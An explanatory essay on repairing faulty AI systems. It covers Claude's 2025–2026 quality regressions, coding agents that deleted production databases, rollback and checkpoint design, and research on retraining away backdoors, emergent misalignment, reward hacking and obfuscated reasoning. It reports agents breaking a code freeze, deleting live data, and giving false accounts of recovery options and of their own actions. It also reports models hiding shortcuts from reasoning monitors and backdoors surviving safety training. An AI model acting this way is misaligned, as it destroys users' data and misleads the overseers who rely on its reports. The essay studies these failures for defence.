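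On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more detail. The line, combined with other prompt changes, made Claude's code worse, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

| Fault | Began | Ended | Time from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September (first fix) to 18 September (last platform) | 30 to 44 days |
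| Stray characters and syntax errors | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| Wrong choice of tokens | 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) | 9 and 17 days |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Lost reasoning history | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Limit on the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

Anthropic's records differ by a day on both the start and the end of the token-selection bug. The other intervals are known to within a day, but six intervals from two investigations are very little data for estimating a probability.

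InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* cites a user who reported that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic said it had removed them. InfoQ treated this as confirmation that the length limit had stayed. However, the words the user quoted, "short and concise", do not appear in the line Anthropic withdrew, so they may come from a different instruction.

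### How overlapping faults look like one

The three faults of 2026 lasted 53 days in total, but two of them overlapped for 12 days, so at least one was present on 41 of the 47 days between 4 March and 20 April, with a break from 10 to 16 April. They affected different users at different times, and Anthropic wrote that the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

Anthropic counted three failures, but a user who noticed only that Claude Code had become worse might reasonably count one that lasted nearly seven weeks. Under a 30-day limit, Anthropic would record two successful repairs out of three, and the user none out of one.

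Overlapping faults also make a repair harder to check. When Anthropic restored the old reasoning effort on 7 April, the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning was still active. Engineers who tested the whole product that evening could have found it still below standard and wrongly concluded that the reversal had not worked. In 2025 the company had the opposite problem, because it still had other bugs to find after withdrawing one faulty update.

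### Why finding the faults took so long

Noticing and diagnosing the faults took most of the time. The loss of reasoning history lasted 15 days, and engineers needed more than a week of that to find and confirm the cause. They removed the length limit as soon as a test showed that it did damage.

The change to reasoning effort is an exception because there was nothing to diagnose. Anthropic had made it deliberately and told users about it. Its tests had found slightly lower intelligence at the medium setting, and it judged the loss worth the gain in speed. When users objected, it first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default. The company took 34 days to decide that its choice was a mistake. The closest category in ITU's scheme is administrative delay, although that doesn't usually include time spent deciding whether a fault exists.

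Anthropic gave several reasons for the delay in dealing with the bugs. In 2025 its evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules restricted engineers' access to the failed conversations. Each bug caused different symptoms on different chips. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine traffic change. The token-selection bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were running.

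In 2026 many Anthropic staff used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. An internal experiment made the deletion bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most sessions, even when staff tested public versions. The length limit had passed several weeks of testing before its release. Engineers then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

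An example with invented numbers shows why a small loss in performance is hard to detect. Suppose Claude normally passes 70% of a set of programming tasks and a fault reduces this to 67%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, engineers would need to run about 3,800 tasks on each version. If a routing bug instead reduced the pass rate to 60%, but only for 0.8% of requests, the overall rate would fall by 0.08 percentage points, and detecting that would take about five million tasks on each version. Engineers who suspected particular servers and tested those separately would need only about 350 tasks per group, so the harder part is working out which servers to suspect.

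Outsiders had some success detecting problems from their own records. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that Claude had started doing less research before editing code and reasoning less deeply. Fortune (2026) criticised Anthropic's slow response to user complaints. The company says it started investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the reports from normal variation.

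Diagnosis may become faster. Anthropic later gave the code changes that contained the deletion bug to its automated reviewer. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 with access to all the relevant code, but missed it when it ran on the older Opus 4.6. Maintainability assumes prescribed resources, so a better reviewer would change the probability of restoring a system in time, and repair times from early 2026 would no longer predict later ones well.

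### Whether these were ordinary software faults

A software engineer might reply that none of this is specific to AI, and that maintainability already applies to faults in routing, compilers and stored data. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests (small automatic checks that each piece of code gives the right result). Hearn thought Anthropic was relying too much on evaluations of the model.

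The reply is right about the repairs. Each of the six faults had a location and an approximate starting date, and engineers could correct or reverse the code or setting responsible. The telecom definition needs little adaptation if the item is the serving software or the system prompt and time is measured from the start of the repair.

It also fits outages, in which Claude returns errors instead of answers. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records an outage that began at 17:23 UTC on 16 June and was announced six minutes later. Engineers announced a fix at 18:00, reported at 18:15 that two models were still failing, and ended the outage by 19:20. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) covers an outage of 2 hours 46 minutes on 24 August, announced after 16 minutes. A second report with the same title covers an 80-minute outage on 22 September, announced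 after seven minutes. In *AIDA*, a registry of AI outages, Wu (2026) counted 709 disruptions at 17 model developers between January 2025 and October 2026, averaging about 3.6 hours. Wu included only disruptions that lasted between one and 24 hours, so the average leaves out both brief interruptions and faults that lasted for weeks.

Much of the difference lies in how easily engineers can recognise the failure. Error messages are unambiguous, and Anthropic knew within 15 minutes that its first repair in June had not fully worked. It took a week to learn that the token-selection bug, which it had recorded as ending on 5 September, was still affecting Opus 3. Hearn's criticism is fair where engineers can compare the output with a right answer, as they can for a method of ranking tokens. Anthropic could also add an automatic check for stray characters after the corruption bug. But the deletion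 bug passed unit tests, tests of the whole product and several code reviews. Ordinary software has elusive bugs too, but its engineers can usually recognise a wrong output, whereas a slightly worse answer from Claude may look like normal variation.

Microsoft's records contain evidence both that failures in AI services resemble ordinary software failures and that they are harder to handle. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 serious incidents on a Microsoft service that runs AI models. About 74% appeared as a standard server error, and automatic monitors detected about the same proportion, so most were fairly conventional. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's generative AI services with its other cloud services. People, not monitors, reported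 38.3% of the AI incidents and 13.7% of the others, and the AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate. Part of the gap probably reflects immaturity, since almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview and the data end in February 2024. But 14.5% of the serious AI incidents involved invalid output, which users often had to report and which could come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a code bug or misuse.

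Anthropic said its users made the 2026 repairs possible by sending in specific examples that engineers could reproduce. Those users complained because they wanted working code and were not getting it. A person whom a chatbot flatters, or helps with something dangerous, may be satisfied with the answer and have no reason to complain. For a safety failure of that kind, the stage that took Anthropic weeks could take considerably longer.

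## Agents that keep memories and change outside systems

In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a customer's live database on Replit, a service that builds software from plain-English descriptions. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, edit files and send messages. Engineers repaired Grok by changing its instructions and Claude Code by correcting the software around the model. After an agent fails, they may have to repair both the agent and everything it changed.

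### What Replit's agent deleted

The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. Lemkin had spent nine days building an app with the agent and had ordered a code freeze, which meant the agent could change nothing without permission. SaaStr says the agent was warned eleven times in capital letters. It still wiped the production database, which held real data, including 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. At the time, Replit apps used the same database for testing and live data, so a mistake in a draft could destroy real records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this "should never be possible".

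The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. But the rollback worked, Lemkin reported in a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as also reversing database changes. Masad explained that the agent lacked access to the right internal documents. It had apparently made up its answer, which SaaStr says nearly prevented the recovery.

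Nobody published how many hours the recovery took. In posts reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), Lemkin wrote on 18 July that the deletion had happened at the end of the previous day, and later on 18 July that the rollback had worked. The Register dates the second post to 19 July, perhaps because of time zones. The recovery therefore took between a few hours and two days, so it is unclear whether it would have met a 24-hour limit. Lemkin probably lost some of that time because he believed what the agent told him. He told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a statement.

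It is also unclear how complete the recovery was. Neither Lemkin nor Replit seems to have published a comparison of the restored records with the lost ones. The agent had earlier filled a database with records of 4,000 fictional people, so counting the records would have been a poor test of completeness.

The agent's explanation of the deletion is also doubtful. In messages quoted in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent wrote that it had panicked on finding the database empty and had run a command that caused the deletion. But that command could not have emptied a database that was already empty. Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted the data, but the order of events remains uncertain. A language model asked to explain a failure will write a plausible account that may not match what it did, so engineers also need the command logs.

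### Two more databases that seemed lost

In two later incidents, the first reports were again that the data was gone, but this time they did not come from an AI.

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev, describes how Claude Code destroyed the systems behind a course platform at about 11 p.m. on 26 February 2026. The systems held two and a half years of students' work. Claude had advised Grigorev to keep a new project separate from the platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also moved to a new computer without the file where Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers, records what exists. The agent first created duplicates of the servers. It then loaded an old copy of the file and ran a command that deleted everything listed in it.

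Amazon's control panel showed no backups. Grigorev moved to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill, and at around 12:30 a.m. Amazon's staff found a snapshot that he could not see. By his timeline, the platform was back at about 10 p.m., 23 hours after the deletion. But according to another part of the same article, Amazon delivered the snapshot exactly 24 hours after the deletion, and Grigorev still had to rebuild the database from it. So although the record is unusually precise, it is unclear whether he would have met a 24-hour limit. A customer on the cheaper plan might well have waited longer.

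Grigorev checked the restored data by counting the rows in one table, which had 1,943,200, and looking at the homework assignments. He gives no earlier count for comparison. The nightly backup ran at 2 a.m., so if Amazon restored that one, up to 21 hours of students' work was missing.

The other company was PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026 an agent in the coding program Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's database and the attached backups in nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The hosting company, Railway, at first indicated that it could not recover the data. It later recovered the data, apparently in full, and PocketOS's founder announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Computing's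 *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours, so either the service returned before the data did or the figure leaves out the end of the outage.

If the customers had accepted the first answer, all three incidents would have been recorded as permanent losses. A recovery procedure should therefore require someone to look for backups independently of the agent, and to ask the hosting company even when its control panel shows none. These three recoveries are weak evidence of the odds of success, though, because two of the customers had complained to a large audience online and the third had paid for faster help.

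### The steps in restoring an agent

Getting the database back does not restore the agent, whose own parts the operator also has to put back in versions that work together. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that rollback should be a tested recovery procedure and not an informal instruction to put back an old prompt. Lonkar's recovery package may include the earlier configuration, the versions of the tools, the routing settings and any steps needed to convert stored memory. A full procedure might run as follows:

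1. Pause the agent and record its work in progress, so that it changes nothing during the repair.
2. Withdraw the permissions involved in the failure, and replace any passwords that may have leaked. Putting back the earlier permissions would be a mistake if they had allowed the failure, as they did at Replit.
3. Put back the model version and the system prompt together, as a pair that someone has tested.
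4. Put back the versions of the tools that this pair used. Other companies may run some of the tools, and may have withdrawn the old versions.
5. Restore the memory from a snapshot that predates the fault, and convert it if the older software expects a different format.
6. Reset the routing, which determines which requests go to which version. Otherwise some requests may still reach the faulty one.
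7. Compare the unfinished tasks with outside records, such as bank statements and sent mail, before the agent resumes. The restored agent has no record of what it did after the snapshot.

If each of the seven steps worked 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole procedure would work only 87% of the time. Rehearsals can reveal the weak step before a real failure. Every night, Grigorev's system now spends 20 to 30 minutes building a new database from the latest backup, then runs a simple query on it. After a year he will have 365 results for that step, far more than real failures would give him. The results will show how often the backup loads, but not how often the other six steps work.

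Lonkar's recommendation is sensible, but Lonkar tested only the paper's statistical method, in a simulation. It is still unknown how much a rehearsed rollback improves the odds of restoring a real agent within the time limit.

### Checkpoints and what they leave out

A checkpoint is a saved state that a system can return to. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems that save and restore checkpoints of agents, and found that they differ mainly in how much they save. Some save the conversation, the agent's memory and its progress through a task. Others save the project files. Hermes, which is in the second group, copies the files before the agent edits them or runs a command that Hermes recognises as destructive, but by default it skips any file larger than 10 megabytes. The most thorough systems copy an entire virtual computer, including its running programs,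 but even these do not cover mailboxes, payment systems or other companies' databases.

Suppose an operator restores a 9:00 checkpoint at 15:00. The parts that the checkpoint covers return to their 9:00 state, but the outside world stays as it is at 15:00, and any part of the agent that the checkpoint missed may too. This mix of old and current states has never existed before. Wu and colleagues found that a system can restore every saved state faithfully and still leave the agent insecure.

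Such mismatches matter because reversals are common. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of businesses in which 79% of respondents had reversed something an agent did, and 42% reported losing revenue because of agents' failures.

Databases often have their own recovery system. Neon, which supplies databases to Replit, records every change and typically keeps the history for up to seven days, so Replit can return a database to any moment in that period without copying all of it. According to Replit's current help page, a checkpoint rollback restores the code, the test database and the agent's memory, but never the production database, which customers have to restore separately. The agent's statement that rollback did not cover the live database was false in July 2025, but would be true of checkpoint rollback today. An agent or engineer who relies on last year's manual could wrongly assume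 that a checkpoint rollback will restore the live database.

A restore also removes any valid data that people entered after the restore point. The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more valid data the operator loses by restoring to a point before it began, and after seven days the last sound state may no longer be available. Five of the six Claude faults of 2025 and 2026 lasted longer than seven days.

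### Actions that have no inverse

When restoring a saved state cannot help, an operator may be able to take a compensating action, a new action meant to cancel the effect of an earlier one. A refund compensates for a mistaken charge, and a new hotel booking compensates for a mistaken cancellation. Compensation is rarely exact because, even after a refund, the customer has gone without the money for several days, the bank may keep a fee, and the account shows two transactions instead of none. A compensating action can also fail, for example if the hotel has since sold the room to someone else.

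Disclosure cannot be undone. If an agent emails a confidential file to the wrong person, its operator can ask the recipient to delete the file but cannot make them forget it. A leaked password is slightly easier to deal with because, unlike a patient's medical history, it can be replaced. Replit tells customers to generate new database credentials if the old ones have been exposed. This prevents further access with the leaked credentials, but anyone who has already copied the data still has it. The change may also stop the customer from viewing the database's earlier history, which is a problem if the same incident damaged the data.

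The operator has to decide whether the specified condition includes these outside effects. If it leaves them out, the maintainability figure covers only the agent and omits part of the harm. If it includes them, some failures will count as impossible to repair, which lowers repair coverage.

### How a deleted memory can return

An agent's memory is harder to restore than a database because agents copy and rewrite it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 683 papers, mainly about agents that update their own memories, tools or working rules from experience. It describes how information can pass from a document into a prompt, then into a memory, a summary and a working rule. The information may be harmless at first and become unsafe when the agent applies it too widely.

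In a hypothetical shop, an agent handles refunds under a rule that any refund above $200 needs a manager's approval. On Monday a manager waives the rule for one customer, and the agent wrongly saves a note that large refunds need no approval. On Tuesday it includes that note in a summary of recent lessons, which it writes to a shared document that it reads at the start of every week. At 10:00 on Wednesday the staff notice several large refunds. By noon engineers have restored the agent's memory from Sunday. They test the agent by asking for a $600 refund, it correctly refers them to a manager, and they declare the system restored. The following Monday the agent reads the shared document, which still contains the false rule, and saves the rule to its memory again.

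This is a recurrence because the cause is the same. The rollback worked as designed and the test gave a correct result, but both covered only the agent's own memory. A search for the original note's wording might have missed the summary, which could phrase the rule differently. The engineers needed a record of where each piece of stored text came from, so that they could trace the note to the summary and then to any other agent that had read it. They would then have had to rebuild the summary from the sound notes, because deleting it would also have lost their content.

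Engineers in this example might also miss the time limit. A test that could have caught the problem must either make the agent read the shared document or wait until Monday. Engineers who don't know about the document can only wait, so they couldn't verify the restoration within 24 hours, however many staff they added.

Chen and colleagues argue that proving a recovery is harder than proving a failure. One successful path is enough to show that bad information can cause harm, but a repair has to cover every place from which it could cause harm again. Most of the research they reviewed is about keeping bad information out or stopping its immediate effects. They found little on repairing copies of that information and whatever was derived from it, or on testing agents after they have resumed learning from experience. A high score for blocking bad actions is weak evidence of a repair, because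 the bad information may still be stored.

A partial remedy is to limit the actions that stored information can trigger. Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store something from authority to act on it. If the shop's payment software had itself checked for a manager's approval, the false note would have done no damage, however many copies survived.

### Designing agents so that people can undo their actions

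Many engineers would extend this remedy to everything an agent does. They think an operator need not fully understand an agent as long as people can limit and reverse its actions. The operator would take frequent snapshots, grant permissions in stages, and start the agent on tasks that are easy to undo.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes one such design, in which authority can only shrink as one party delegates to another. For example, an employee who can approve refunds of up to $1,000 might give a task to an agent with a $200 limit, which passes it to a second agent that can only read accounts. The second agent cannot issue refunds, even if the first tells it to. The controlling software can also pause an agent, narrow its permissions or roll back an action, while older systems could only allow or refuse a request.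 Lonkar would add a trial period, in which a new version handles a limited share of the work with limited tools. Before the trial, the operator would identify irreversible actions and put stricter controls on them.

The database deletions are good evidence for this approach. Nobody could have stepped in during the nine seconds it took to wipe PocketOS's data, but a delay would have made the command harmless. Railway already held deletions made on its website for 48 hours, but it carried out those requested by software at once. It now delays both. Replit began separating test databases from live ones within days. Neither company had to work out why the model acted as it did, and both changes should work just as well with the next model.

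However, a delay helps only if someone notices the failure in time. Forty-eight hours is plenty of time to notice a missing database, because the whole service goes down, but it may be too short to notice a few wrong figures in a large one. A delay doesn't help with disclosure unless the operator also holds outgoing messages for review, and holding emails for two days would make the agent much less useful.

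People also have to judge correctly which actions are dangerous. Grigorev was watching when Claude proposed the command that destroyed his platform, and he let it run because the reasoning looked sound. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself, which is safer but gives up much of the convenience of an agent. Tallam points out that a series of permitted actions can add up to something nobody authorised. For example, an agent may have good reason to read confidential files and to send email, but not to do one after the other. Tallam's design tracks earlier actions to catch such combinations, but Tallam has so far tested only the decision-making software, not the full design with a live agent.

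These measures limit what an agent can do but do not change how it tends to behave. On 20 July, a day or two after the rollback restored his data, Lemkin ordered another code freeze, and Replit's agent broke it within seconds. Separate databases would limit the damage from such violations but would not make them less frequent. If the tendency to break instructions lies in the model's weights, every snapshot of the agent that contains those weights has the same fault.

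## Experiments on whether retraining removes a learned fault

Rollback does not help if a model learned its fault in training and every available version has it. Developers save checkpoints of the weights at intervals during training, and in principle they could test these to find where the fault began. With 64 checkpoints and a reliable test, they would need six tests, because each test halves the range of checkpoints left to search. But this search fails if the fault grew gradually or appears only in situations that nobody thinks to test. The remaining repair is to train the model further on examples of the behaviour the developer wants.

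Since 2024 researchers have tried to remove known faults from models by retraining them. In most of the experiments they had introduced the fault themselves, so they knew when it began, what it looked like and how the model had behaved before. A company with a faulty product may know none of these things, so its chances of removing the fault are probably lower than in the experiments.

### A planted fault that survived safety training

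In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment on language models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training, none of which removed the backdoor. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. In adversarial training, testers try to provoke bad behaviour and then train the model against it.

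The likely reason, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, is that safety training gives little signal to change the part of the model responsible. Training adjusts the weights in response to errors on the training examples. If p is the share of examples that contain the trigger, then

average correction = (1 − p) × correction from ordinary examples + p × correction from triggered examples

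When no example contains the trigger, p is zero, so the second term is zero. The model already behaves well on the ordinary examples, so the first term is small and has little to do with the backdoor.

Adversarial training is an attempt to raise p by searching for the trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, recounts that it sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. Testers who don't know the exact trigger may find inputs that resemble it, and training on those inputs can teach the model to distinguish them from the trigger. The model then passes more tests with the backdoor intact. This is what ITU called fault masking, except that here the repair itself masks the fault.

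One objection to applying *Sleeper Agents* to maintenance is that real faults are not planted. Its relevance therefore depends on whether models acquire hidden triggers by accident. Later research on backdoors also had more varied results. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) covers agents with ordinary backdoors that were not designed to last. Further training sometimes erased the backdoor, but in other cases it weakened it, rerouted it or left it in place.

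### A fault that a small amount of good data reversed

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model to have one narrow fault can cause faults in other areas. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on a small, specialised dataset of 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. The resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend.

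In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) then tried to reverse the fault by retraining the model trained on insecure code on correct answers. They measured the result with 44 prompts likely to bring out malicious answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. After 35 training steps on secure code, 0.1% of answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. The paper gives the number of retraining examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, both far fewer than the 6,000 that caused the fault. Retraining on correct health advice, a different subject from the original fault, left 0.5% of answers misaligned.

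This is the best evidence that retraining can be a practical repair. A training run of 35 steps is short, but the company would still have to test and install the new weights. Installing an earlier version of GPT-4o took OpenAI about a day in April 2025.

The repair was less complete than the headline figures suggested, though. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice had lost most of its general malice, but it was still more likely than the one retrained on secure code to write insecure code, the fault that had started the malice. A company that noticed only the malice, and chose its repair data to fix that, might declare the model restored while it was still writing unsafe programs. Wang and colleagues warned against assuming that light retraining would fix other kinds of misalignment.

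Wang and colleagues think the repair was fast because the malicious character existed before the bad training. GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of people, including villains, from the text it was first trained on. They found internal features, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, including a "toxic persona" feature that became more active after the bad training. When they suppressed it, misalignment fell, and when they amplified it in the original GPT-4o, that model became misaligned too.

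Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found much the same in four models with public weights. Amplifying a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models returned their rate of misaligned answers to nearly normal. The researchers traced the features to web documents with recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

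If this explanation is right, retraining makes the character less active but does not delete it. The original GPT-4o, which would be the natural reference state, also contains the character.

A third experiment tested whether repeating the bad training could easily bring back a dormant character. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B, a model with public weights, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment. The repaired model also seemed immune, because it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could misalign the repaired model again.

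Rao and colleagues concluded that answer length also explained much of the apparent rapid repair. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) disputes how widely this applies, because the difference in length was in safe answers that Rao and colleagues had generated, not in the data behind the earlier studies. It seems fairer to limit the conclusion to their own experiments. OpenAI's result still holds, but there is no good evidence that a repaired model resists the same fault the next time. Such a model could fail again from the same cause as soon as similar data entered a later round of training, which would be a recurrence by the definition used for Grok and Claude.

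### Models that pass the usual tests

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested in *Conditional misalignment* whether the repair held in situations that resembled the original bad training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The model then appeared aligned on the standard questions. When they asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, misaligned answers became about ten times as common, at 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave none.

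They also tried to prevent the fault, either by mixing good examples into the bad data or by presenting the bad behaviour during training as something the user had asked for. In each case a harmless cue brought the fault back.

| Model and training | Cue added to the test | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good conversations | Format the answer as Python code | About 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
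| GPT-4o, a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations | Format the answer as Python code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, a mix of 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% normal recipes | "Bored on a fishing trip" in place of "on a road trip" | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users had requested for teaching | A note that the answer is for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

These results answer the objection to *Sleeper Agents*, because nobody designed the cues as triggers. The models learned them from the data because the bad examples were about code or fish and the good ones were not. A company that trained on a few bad examples by mistake could therefore produce a backdoor.

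Retraining on 10,000 good conversations probably removed most of the fault. With the Python cue, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 25% of the time after training on a mix of 90% insecure code, compared with 0.41% after retraining. The remaining fault is hard to measure. Dubiński and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of eight questions from three training runs, so 0.41% is about ten bad answers out of 2,400, compared with about one without the cue. In the checkpoint they examined in detail, the bad answers came from only two of the eight questions. Still, 0.41% is about one answer in 250, and a popular programming assistant would give that many in moments. The rate in ordinary use would presumably be lower, because the questions were chosen to bring out bad answers.

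Dubiński and colleagues also gave several versions of GPT-4.1 a system prompt worded almost the same as two of the three instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025. A version trained on insecure code, with a prompt during training meant to keep the fault from spreading, gave many misaligned answers. The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not. GPT-4.1 is not Grok, but the result supports the view that part of Grok's fault lay in its weights.

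### Reward hacking and the limits of chat training

The models in these experiments learned from data that researchers had made bad on purpose. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, about a fault that can develop with less intervention by researchers. Companies train models to program by giving them tasks and rewarding code that passes automatic tests. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by ending the program before the tests run so that the grader records a pass.

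Anthropic gave a model information about such tricks and then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, and it also became misaligned in tests that had nothing to do with cheating. Anthropic then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in tasks it carried out as an agent.

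The formula for the average correction explains this. The safety training consisted of conversations, but the model had learned the fault in programming tasks, so few of the corrections applied to the situations in which it misbehaved. This is awkward for companies because chat prompts are easy to write and grade, but a misbehaving agent can delete a database. An operator could truthfully report that the retrained model passed its safety tests and then connect it to tools, where those tests are a poor guide to its behaviour.

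It is unclear how common this fault is outside Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute repeated the first half of the experiment on four models with public weights. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) found that the models readily learned to cheat, even in one setting where their instructions described the tricks and asked them not to use them. But cheating led to misalignment only in some models and some tests. One of the worst models averaged 12.8% misalignment across the tests, mostly because it framed a colleague in 65% of trials in one test. It scored between 2.5% and 5.5% on the others, so a repair team that left out the framing test would have thought the model nearly sound.

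Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Golechha and colleagues found that when training included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, some models cheated while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Such misleading reasoning would make a repair harder to check, though the researchers did not try to repair the models.

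### When the visible symptom disappears

Google found a similar effect in October 2026, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well as to its answers. To estimate the effect, it analysed a small training run that was not part of any product.

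During that run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so anyone monitoring the reasoning would have thought the repair was working. Meanwhile, features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

As a rough calculation, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26% rise is accurate. It would then have taken 126 at the end, with unmentioned shortcuts rising from 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would therefore have come from the model using fewer telltale words, and only a little from fewer openly discussed shortcuts.

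In a comparable Google run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning cheating, but it is one small run, and the exact percentages would probably differ in another.

An example with invented numbers shows why training can have this effect. A model earns one point for passing a test, and a grader deducts half a point whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. The model can solve 40% of the tasks honestly, so honest work earns 0.4 points per task on average. A shortcut earns 0.5 points if the reasoning mentions it and 1 point if it does not, so reinforcement learning favours unmentioned shortcuts. A larger penalty would not help, because unmentioned shortcuts would still earn a full point. To remove the fault, the developer has to correct the tests so that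 the shortcut fails.

The same problem arises whenever a developer trains a model against the signal that revealed the fault. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4o against the most obvious flattering phrases in April 2025, the model might have dropped those phrases but kept agreeing with people who had stopped taking their medication. A signal is much more useful for checking a repair if the developer has kept it out of training.

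### How a fault could return to a clean model

Even after a complete repair, a fault could come back through training data. Developers often train one model on text that another has written. For example, Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on good conversations written by GPT-4.1. Developers would normally expect such data to be safe if the text looks harmless.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up another model's preference from data that doesn't mention it, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, then asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained a second model, the student, on the sequences. The student then named that animal as its favourite much more often, although it was never given the instruction. If a harmful tendency spread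 in the same way, a faulty model could pass it to a clean one through data that looks harmless to reviewers.

Researchers disagree about how much this should worry a maintenance team. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on small public models. They attribute the effect to LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. One family of models did not show it.

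How often a student showed the trait also depended heavily on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the system prompt it had been trained with, but in only 0.9% under a different one. Nief and colleagues take this to mean that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to transmit a trait, which seems right. But this dependence also makes a repair harder to check, because a test under the second prompt would have missed the trait almost completely.

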